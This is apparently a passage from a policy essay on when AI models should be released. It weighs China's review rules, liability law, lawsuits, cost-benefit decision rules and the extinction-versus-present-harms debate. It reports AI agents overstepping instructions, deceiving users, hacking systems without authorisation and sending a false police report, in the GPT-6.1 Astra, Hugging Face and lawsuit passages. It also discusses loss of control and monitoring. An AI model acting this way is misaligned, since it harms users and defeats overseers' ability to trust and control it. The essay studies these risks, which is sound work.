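These quotas allow some serious failures. Privacy and personal information are two of the 31 risks, so they need only 40 of the 2,000 questions, or 2%. A model could get all 40 wrong and still pass if it answered nearly everything else well. The test also examines answers one at a time, so it would catch an insult to women but could miss a model that gives a woman worse medical advice than a man with the same symptoms. That may be why an audit found Alibaba's Qwen recommending less pain medication for women, even though Chinese developers test for sex discrimination.

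China's rules have delayed products without stopping the industry. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until 31 August, after the rules took effect. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 generative AI services.

The clearest known effect of China's review system is political censorship. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models with questions about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping, and that one company failed without learning exactly why. "Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China" (2026), by Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, compared Chinese and foreign models on 145 political questions and found that the Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. No comparable evidence shows how much fraud,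 discrimination or privacy loss the system has prevented.

The rules also fit open weights poorly because they regulate services to the Chinese public. None of the 31 risks covers how well a model can hack. A Chinese company can therefore face months of questions about its chatbot's politics, while anyone in the world can download a model as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Liability

Courts usually become involved after someone has been harmed, but the prospect of damages can change what a company releases. Much of the American litigation against chatbot makers uses product liability law, under which a plaintiff can win without proving that the company was careless.

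California's supreme court set out two ways to prove a defective design in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. It is also defective if its design caused the injury and the maker can't show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Under the second test, a jury considers how severe and likely the danger was, and whether a safer design was feasible. A company might make a similar calculation before release, but in court it has to convince a jury that the benefits outweigh the risks.

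Chatbot makers have argued that they provide a service or publish speech rather than sell a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbot a 14-year-old boy had used heavily before he killed himself. The judge wasn't prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. But Character.AI had already barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, probably partly because of the lawsuits.

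The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products, including software and AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult for the victim to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy as such. A fraud victim would have to sue under another law, and a woman shown in a deepfake would have to show that it damaged her health.

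Steven Shavell's "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984) explains that lawsuits deter a company poorly if it couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or if victims are unlikely to sue. A large AI company can afford to compensate a bereaved family but not the victims of a pandemic. Someone who loses $600 to a scam may never learn which model wrote the message. Liability therefore works best for severe harms to individuals that people can trace to one product, such as a death after months of recorded conversations with a chatbot.

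### Suing to stop development, and suing over a slowdown

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, Swenson reported.

The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes company leaders on the risk of human extinction, but the incidents it describes are much smaller. It alleges that AI agents acting without human control tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs argue that these incidents show the companies can't control their models and that the danger will grow as the models become more capable.

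California's Unfair Competition Law lets a court order a business to stop unlawful or unfair practices, and non-profits are using it to seek a freeze on frontier AI at four companies. Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 the state's supreme court accepted that an organisation can meet this requirement through what it spends responding to a threat to its mission, which may help the non-profits. They will probably find it harder to justify a freeze, because a judge who believed every allegation about hacking could require better containment and monitoring and still let the companies train and release models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) covered the case a day after the filing, when no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

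Companies that agree to hold back together face the opposite legal risk. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit, filed in September, alleging that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development and that this may have harmed paying subscribers. Each company may withhold its own model, but a joint delay can look like a cartel restricting supply. That makes it harder for rivals to agree to wait when each would otherwise release a model because the others will. A government could solve this problem by ordering all of them to wait.

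### Whose decision should it be?

When Anthropic chose the first organisations to receive Mythos Preview, it decided who could find their security flaws early. No voter or court had given it that role. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) explains why this might be wrong even if Anthropic chose well. Pettit argues that people lack freedom when someone can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person is kind. A hospital whose defences depend on a company's goodwill is in a similar position.

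The company can answer this objection by saying that it built the model and has no duty to give it to anyone. That answer is less convincing for a product that lets its holders break into everyone else's computers than for most products, where customers can go to a competitor. OpenAI's refusal to name the testers of Astra's strongest hacking abilities strengthens the objection, because the people left out can't compare themselves with those chosen.

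Government control over releases has its own dangers, and some are worse when that control covers everyday harms. Officials of different parties can agree on what a mass poisoning is, but "false information" and "harm to the national image" can mean whatever a government dislikes. China's rules list pornography and subversion together, so a company that complies with the part most parents would support must also enforce the part that protects the Communist Party. Democracies face similar dangers, as the American dispute over "woke" AI shows.

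In the United States, a licensing system could also conflict with the First Amendment. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the government couldn't require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing encryption code. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. Courts haven't settled whether model weights count as speech. The argument for protecting weights is weaker than the one for source code, because people can learn how a program works by reading its code but can't learn much by reading billions of numbers.

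Regulation can also help large companies keep out small ones. George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. China's system partly supports this worry. A company that builds its own public chatbot needs the full assessment, whereas one that uses an already approved model can usually complete a simpler registration. That saves small companies work but also gives them a reason to depend on large ones. The American state laws pose less of this risk because their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

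A narrow, public test reduces the danger of abuse by governments or companies. Judges can check whether a tool makes sexual images of real people without their consent, whatever the judges think of the government, but their opinion of the government would affect whether they think a tool harms the national image. Companies could publish their conditions for early access and let an outside panel hear appeals from organisations they reject. They would have to keep some security details secret, but a hospital would at least know what it needed to show to get access.

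## How the decision changes when all harms count

Whether to release a model depends on which harms and benefits the decision-maker counts. Suppose a company plans to offer a model on its own servers. The model can clone a voice from ten seconds of audio well enough to fool the speaker's family. Its hacking skill is modest, but it is easier to use than open models that can do the same things. It would also save 60 lives a year by helping doctors make diagnoses they would otherwise miss.

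These are its effects in the first year, beyond what people could do with existing tools. The table uses a value of $10 million per life, somewhat less than American regulators typically use.

| Effect of a full release | $ million |
|---|---|
| 60 lives saved | +600 |
| Time saved in ordinary work | +200 |
| Speech for people who have lost their voices, and film dubbing | +20 |
| Voice fraud: 75,000 victims losing $2,000 each | −150 |
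| Break-ins at small organisations | −60 |
| A 1 in 10,000 chance of a $50 billion cyberattack | −5 |

### Three decision rules

Under a threshold rule, the company releases any model that stays below the level of catastrophic danger set in its safety framework. Under a total rule, it releases the model if the total benefits exceed the total harms. A rights rule adds to the total rule the condition that the release must not violate any right on a published list. For example, if the list includes a right not to have one's voice imitated without consent, the company may not release a model that offers voice cloning without checking for consent, even if the total benefits exceed the total harms.

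| What the company releases | Benefits, $ million | Harms, $ million | Threshold rule | Total rule | Rights rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full model | 820 | 215 | Release | Release | Withhold |
| The model without voice cloning | 800 | 65 | Release | Release | Release |
| The voice-cloning tool alone | 20 | 150 | Release | Withhold | Withhold |
| The model without voice cloning but with much stronger hacking skills | 800 | 310 | Withhold | Release | Release |

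The threshold rule allows the voice-cloning tool even though it does more than seven times as much harm as good, because no framework has a threshold for fraud. The total rule blocks the tool when the company sells it alone but allows it as part of the full model, where the medical benefits outweigh the fraud. But those benefits don't depend on voice cloning. A company that compared all its options, instead of asking only whether the total is positive, would remove the tool and raise the net benefit from $605 million to $735 million.

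The rights rule leads to the same choice for a different reason, and would do so even if voice cloning were worth $500 million to honest users. This helps the people whose voices are copied but disadvantages patients who can't speak. A consent check could serve most people in both groups. Users can remove that check from open weights, so under the rights rule the developer would keep the weights private.

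How well a rights rule works depends on which rights it lists. If the list included a right not to face any added risk of a cyberattack, the company could perhaps release the voice-cloning tool, but none of the other three versions. The list also has to allow for imperfect safeguards, as Europe's ban on undressing tools does.

### When counting everything favours release

In the last row of the table, the model has become so much better at hacking that the chance of a $50 billion attack is 1 in 200, an expected loss of $250 million. The model has crossed the threshold, so the company has to withhold it until it has better safeguards. But the model's benefits are still more than twice its harms, and each month of delay would lead to five more deaths. Someone who wants companies to count everyday harms should accept that everyday benefits count too, and that they will sometimes justify releasing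 a model that the company would have to withhold under a threshold.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes this seriously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his September essay calling for slower AI development, he wrote that his father died of a disease that was cured only a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But a company can't attribute all of that hoped-for benefit to its next model. The relevant figure is how many more patients the new model would help than the model their doctors already have.

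The result of the total rule also depends on how much weight the company gives rare disasters. If it counts catastrophic losses triple because societies struggle to recover from them, the harms in the last row rise to $810 million and narrowly exceed the benefits. Either weighting is defensible, and a threshold is a crude way to apply the more cautious one without estimating the probability of an attack, which nobody can do well.

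Existential harm is even harder to include in a total. At $10 million a life, the deaths of all eight billion people now alive would count as a loss of $80,000 trillion. A 1 in 100 million chance of that is an expected loss of $800 million, enough to cancel every benefit of the model without voice cloning. No test can distinguish such a chance from zero, so the decision would depend on a guess, and $150 million of voice fraud would hardly affect it. It makes more sense to judge existential harm separately, with its own tests and reasons for delay, and to use the total for the other harms.

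### GPT-6.1 Astra

Real decisions rarely come with such figures, and one reason for delay can cover harms at several levels. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked without checking back for instructions. Jackson (2026) reported in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it was also more prone to deception than earlier models.

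An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a user's computer or accounts, can do everyday harm this way. OpenAI's safety overview of the earlier GPT-6 Astra gave unauthorised transactions, data loss and excessive access as examples of what the company tests for. Suppose an agent makes an unauthorised payment in one of every 100,000 tasks. If customers give it 50 million tasks a day, it will make 500 unauthorised payments daily, and a deceptive agent may not tell the customers who lose money.

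The same fault could be catastrophic in an agent that is good at hacking. In the Hugging Face breach that summer, OpenAI's models had already attacked a real company in pursuit of a goal. Fears about permanent loss of control usually start with a model that hides what it is doing from its developers.

OpenAI didn't publish enough for outsiders to tell which of these it had in mind. Several scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said the public information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford noted that OpenAI hadn't publicly defined what it meant by a model staying within its scope and authorisation.

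OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has no threshold for deception or overstepping instructions. After an update made GPT-4o flatter users, the company promised that deception and unreliability could block a launch. OpenAI's other framework covers loss of control, but the decision fits best with that promise. In this case OpenAI seems to have been stricter than a catastrophe threshold required.

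### Anthropic's three delays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei described three separate delays at Anthropic. News reports tended to merge them, partly because one was to a new model's release and another was to the training of its successor.

The first was a pause in the general release of new frontier models, after Anthropic found that its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. The second limited internal use of a frontier model while staff continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes both passages and describes the concern as misuse by outsiders and unauthorised actions by the model itself, such as hacking.

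The third delay moved pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January for Anthropic's next model. The delay would last at least six weeks and give the company time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

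The two companies' own examples help to sort these reasons:

| Reason for delay | Harms the company has named | Level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its instructions | Unauthorised transactions, data loss, excessive access (for GPT-6 Astra) | Everyday |
| GPT-6.1 Astra was deceptive | None in particular | Any |
| Anthropic's misuse classifiers were too weak | Cyberattacks and biological weapons | Mostly catastrophic |
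| Anthropic's internal monitoring and controls needed work | Loss of control of a model | Any |
| Anthropic's weights needed better protection | Cyberattacks and biological weapons, if thieves removed the safeguards | Mostly catastrophic |
| Anthropic's next model needed better alignment | Loss of control of a model | Any, including existential |

The entries for Anthropic are less certain than direct statements because they match each reason with dangers Amodei names elsewhere in the essay. Still, neither company named fraud, deepfakes, privacy loss or bias as a reason. The everyday harms behind these delays come from AI agents acting on their own, not from the kinds of misuse and unequal treatment that can affect people who have never used a chatbot.

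How long a delay should last depends on which reason for it matters most. A company can retrain a classifier in weeks, measure the improvement and release the model. Reducing existential risk may take far longer. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. On that view, a six-week delay is negligible, but Amodei considers it substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

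The delay may not have cost Anthropic much in the short run. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, when the company had been publicly traded for only 11 days, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading can have many causes, but this rise gives little reason to think that investors penalize caution.

### Does attention to extinction crowd out present harms?

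Some critics would see a pattern in what the two companies left out. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied to the open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. They argued that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and left out harms from systems already in use, such as the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the spread of synthetic media. A *Nature* editorial that June, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", made a similar complaint.

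Critics of the focus on extinction argue that attention, money and political effort are limited. A legislator who spends a year on a bill about rogue superintelligence has less time for one about biased hiring software. They also argue that talk of extinction makes AI companies' products sound powerful, and gives a leading role in the debate to the engineers who build those products instead of the people affected by them.

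Anthropic (2026) devoted its June proposals for American law to catastrophic risks. But its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that states should stay free to regulate matters such as child safety and consumer protection, so at least on paper, the company was proposing to leave those harms to the states. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, would be willing to let federal law override state rules on deepfakes and child safety, but not on frontier safety. People could still be well protected if the federal rules were strong, but if they were weak, deepfake victims would lose state protections as part of a compromise over extinction risk.

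Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the critics' claim in "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms" (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. They then said how much various risks worried them.

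Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about it but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more to begin with. Worrying more about one danger doesn't seem to make people worry less about another.

This is good evidence about people's opinions after they read a few headlines. It doesn't measure the effect of years of coverage or show how companies and legislators divide their time. Someone can worry equally about two problems but not have enough time to work on both. A fraud team may lose its budget even if the public remains just as concerned about fraud.

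Staffing records would be more useful than surveys. If a company hires 50 people with new money to work on catastrophic risks, it hasn't crowded out other work. If it transfers them from teams that deal with scams and harassment, the critics are right about that company. Anthropic's recent moves are closer to a third possibility. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that dozens of technical staff had moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following. They came from the teams that build its models, so the moves took staff from work on new abilities and apparently not from work on present harms.

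Some safeguards against existential harms also help with other harms. Monitoring that catches an agent breaking into a server could also catch one that empties a customer's account. But neither better weight security nor a better hacking classifier will reveal bias in medical advice. The critics' argument is therefore strongest for harms that need their own tests when no team has a reason to run those tests.

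### Can small harms add up to an existential one?

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks the two sides of this dispute have more in common than they realise. In "Two Types of AI Existential Risk" (2025), she contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until it can't withstand a shock. Her argument has roughly four steps:

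1. AI causes several kinds of serious but survivable harm at once. Her list includes manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights.
2. These harms interact. For example, people who have seen many deepfakes may ignore a genuine emergency broadcast during a cyberattack.
3. The damage builds up faster than institutions can repair it, so society becomes less resilient.
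4. Past some critical point, a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

If all four are true, fraud and deepfakes contribute to existential risk even without superintelligence, so even a company that cares only about extinction has a reason to prevent them.

The first step is the easiest to accept, although some of the harms are smaller so far than many people feared. Hidden political persuasion had little effect in the eight-week American trial, and losses to some kinds of impersonation fell in Britain in 2025. The second step is plausible too, but the defences people adopt against one harm can also reduce others. A bank that delays payments to guard against voice-cloning fraud will stop some ordinary scams as well.

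The third step is the crux. Suppose AI does a certain amount of new damage, *h*, to society's resilience each year, and institutions repair a fixed share, *r*, of the damage that has built up. The total then approaches a limit:

*accumulated damage = h / r*

If AI adds 4 units of damage a year and institutions repair 10% of the accumulated damage each year, the damage levels off at 40 units. If the critical point is 60, society never reaches it. With 7 units a year the limit is 70, and society passes the critical point in the nineteenth year. It would also pass it with 4 units a year if institutions repaired only 5%. A modest change in either rate determines whether society passes the critical point, and nobody has measured either one. People can therefore reasonably accept or reject the argument depending on how well they think courts, banks and newspapers are adapting.

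The last step is the strongest claim. Societies have collapsed before, and the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, but humanity recovered each time. A worldwide, permanent collapse would need something more, such as a war with engineered diseases or a tyranny nobody could overthrow. Kasirzadeh could answer that past societies were less tightly connected, so one region's failure was less likely to bring down the others. She establishes that an accumulative catastrophe is possible, but not how likely it is.

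Even if she is right, her argument helps a company little in deciding whether to release a single model, because one image generator might add a hundredth of a unit. Governments can use the argument better, because they can limit the total from all companies and strengthen the institutions that do the repairs. The argument does weaken the case for leaving everyday harms out of safety frameworks, since a small share of an existential risk can matter more than a large share of a minor one.

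### Too many warnings

If companies withheld models for every kind of harm, the public might stop taking their announcements seriously. Critics called OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 a publicity stunt in 2019, and some security experts were similarly dismissive of the restrictions on Mythos Preview. If a company had already delayed several models for flattering users or producing stereotyped images of nurses, people might ignore its warning about a later model that could shut down hospitals.

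Research on tornado warnings suggests how serious this problem could be. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In "False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties" (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter estimated that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people in areas where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. But JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States for a 2019 study and found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether residents took shelter.

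Unlike a tornado warning, withholding a model protects people even if they don't believe the danger is real. A woman whose photograph would have been turned into a fake nude with an image editor is safer while the company keeps the editor offline, even if she thinks the delay is a publicity stunt. The company's credibility matters more when it needs others to act, for instance to install patches, pass a law or hold back their own models.

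Much of the problem comes from announcements that don't distinguish one danger from another. Suppose a company delays 20 releases, only two of them over catastrophic harm. If it describes all 20 as "safety concerns", a hospital manager who hears about the next delay has reason to think the chance of catastrophic harm is only 1 in 10. If the company names the harm, its severity and what would end the delay, the manager can ignore the 18 and prepare for the two. People learn to discount announcements like OpenAI's, which said that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of a bar but not where the bar was.
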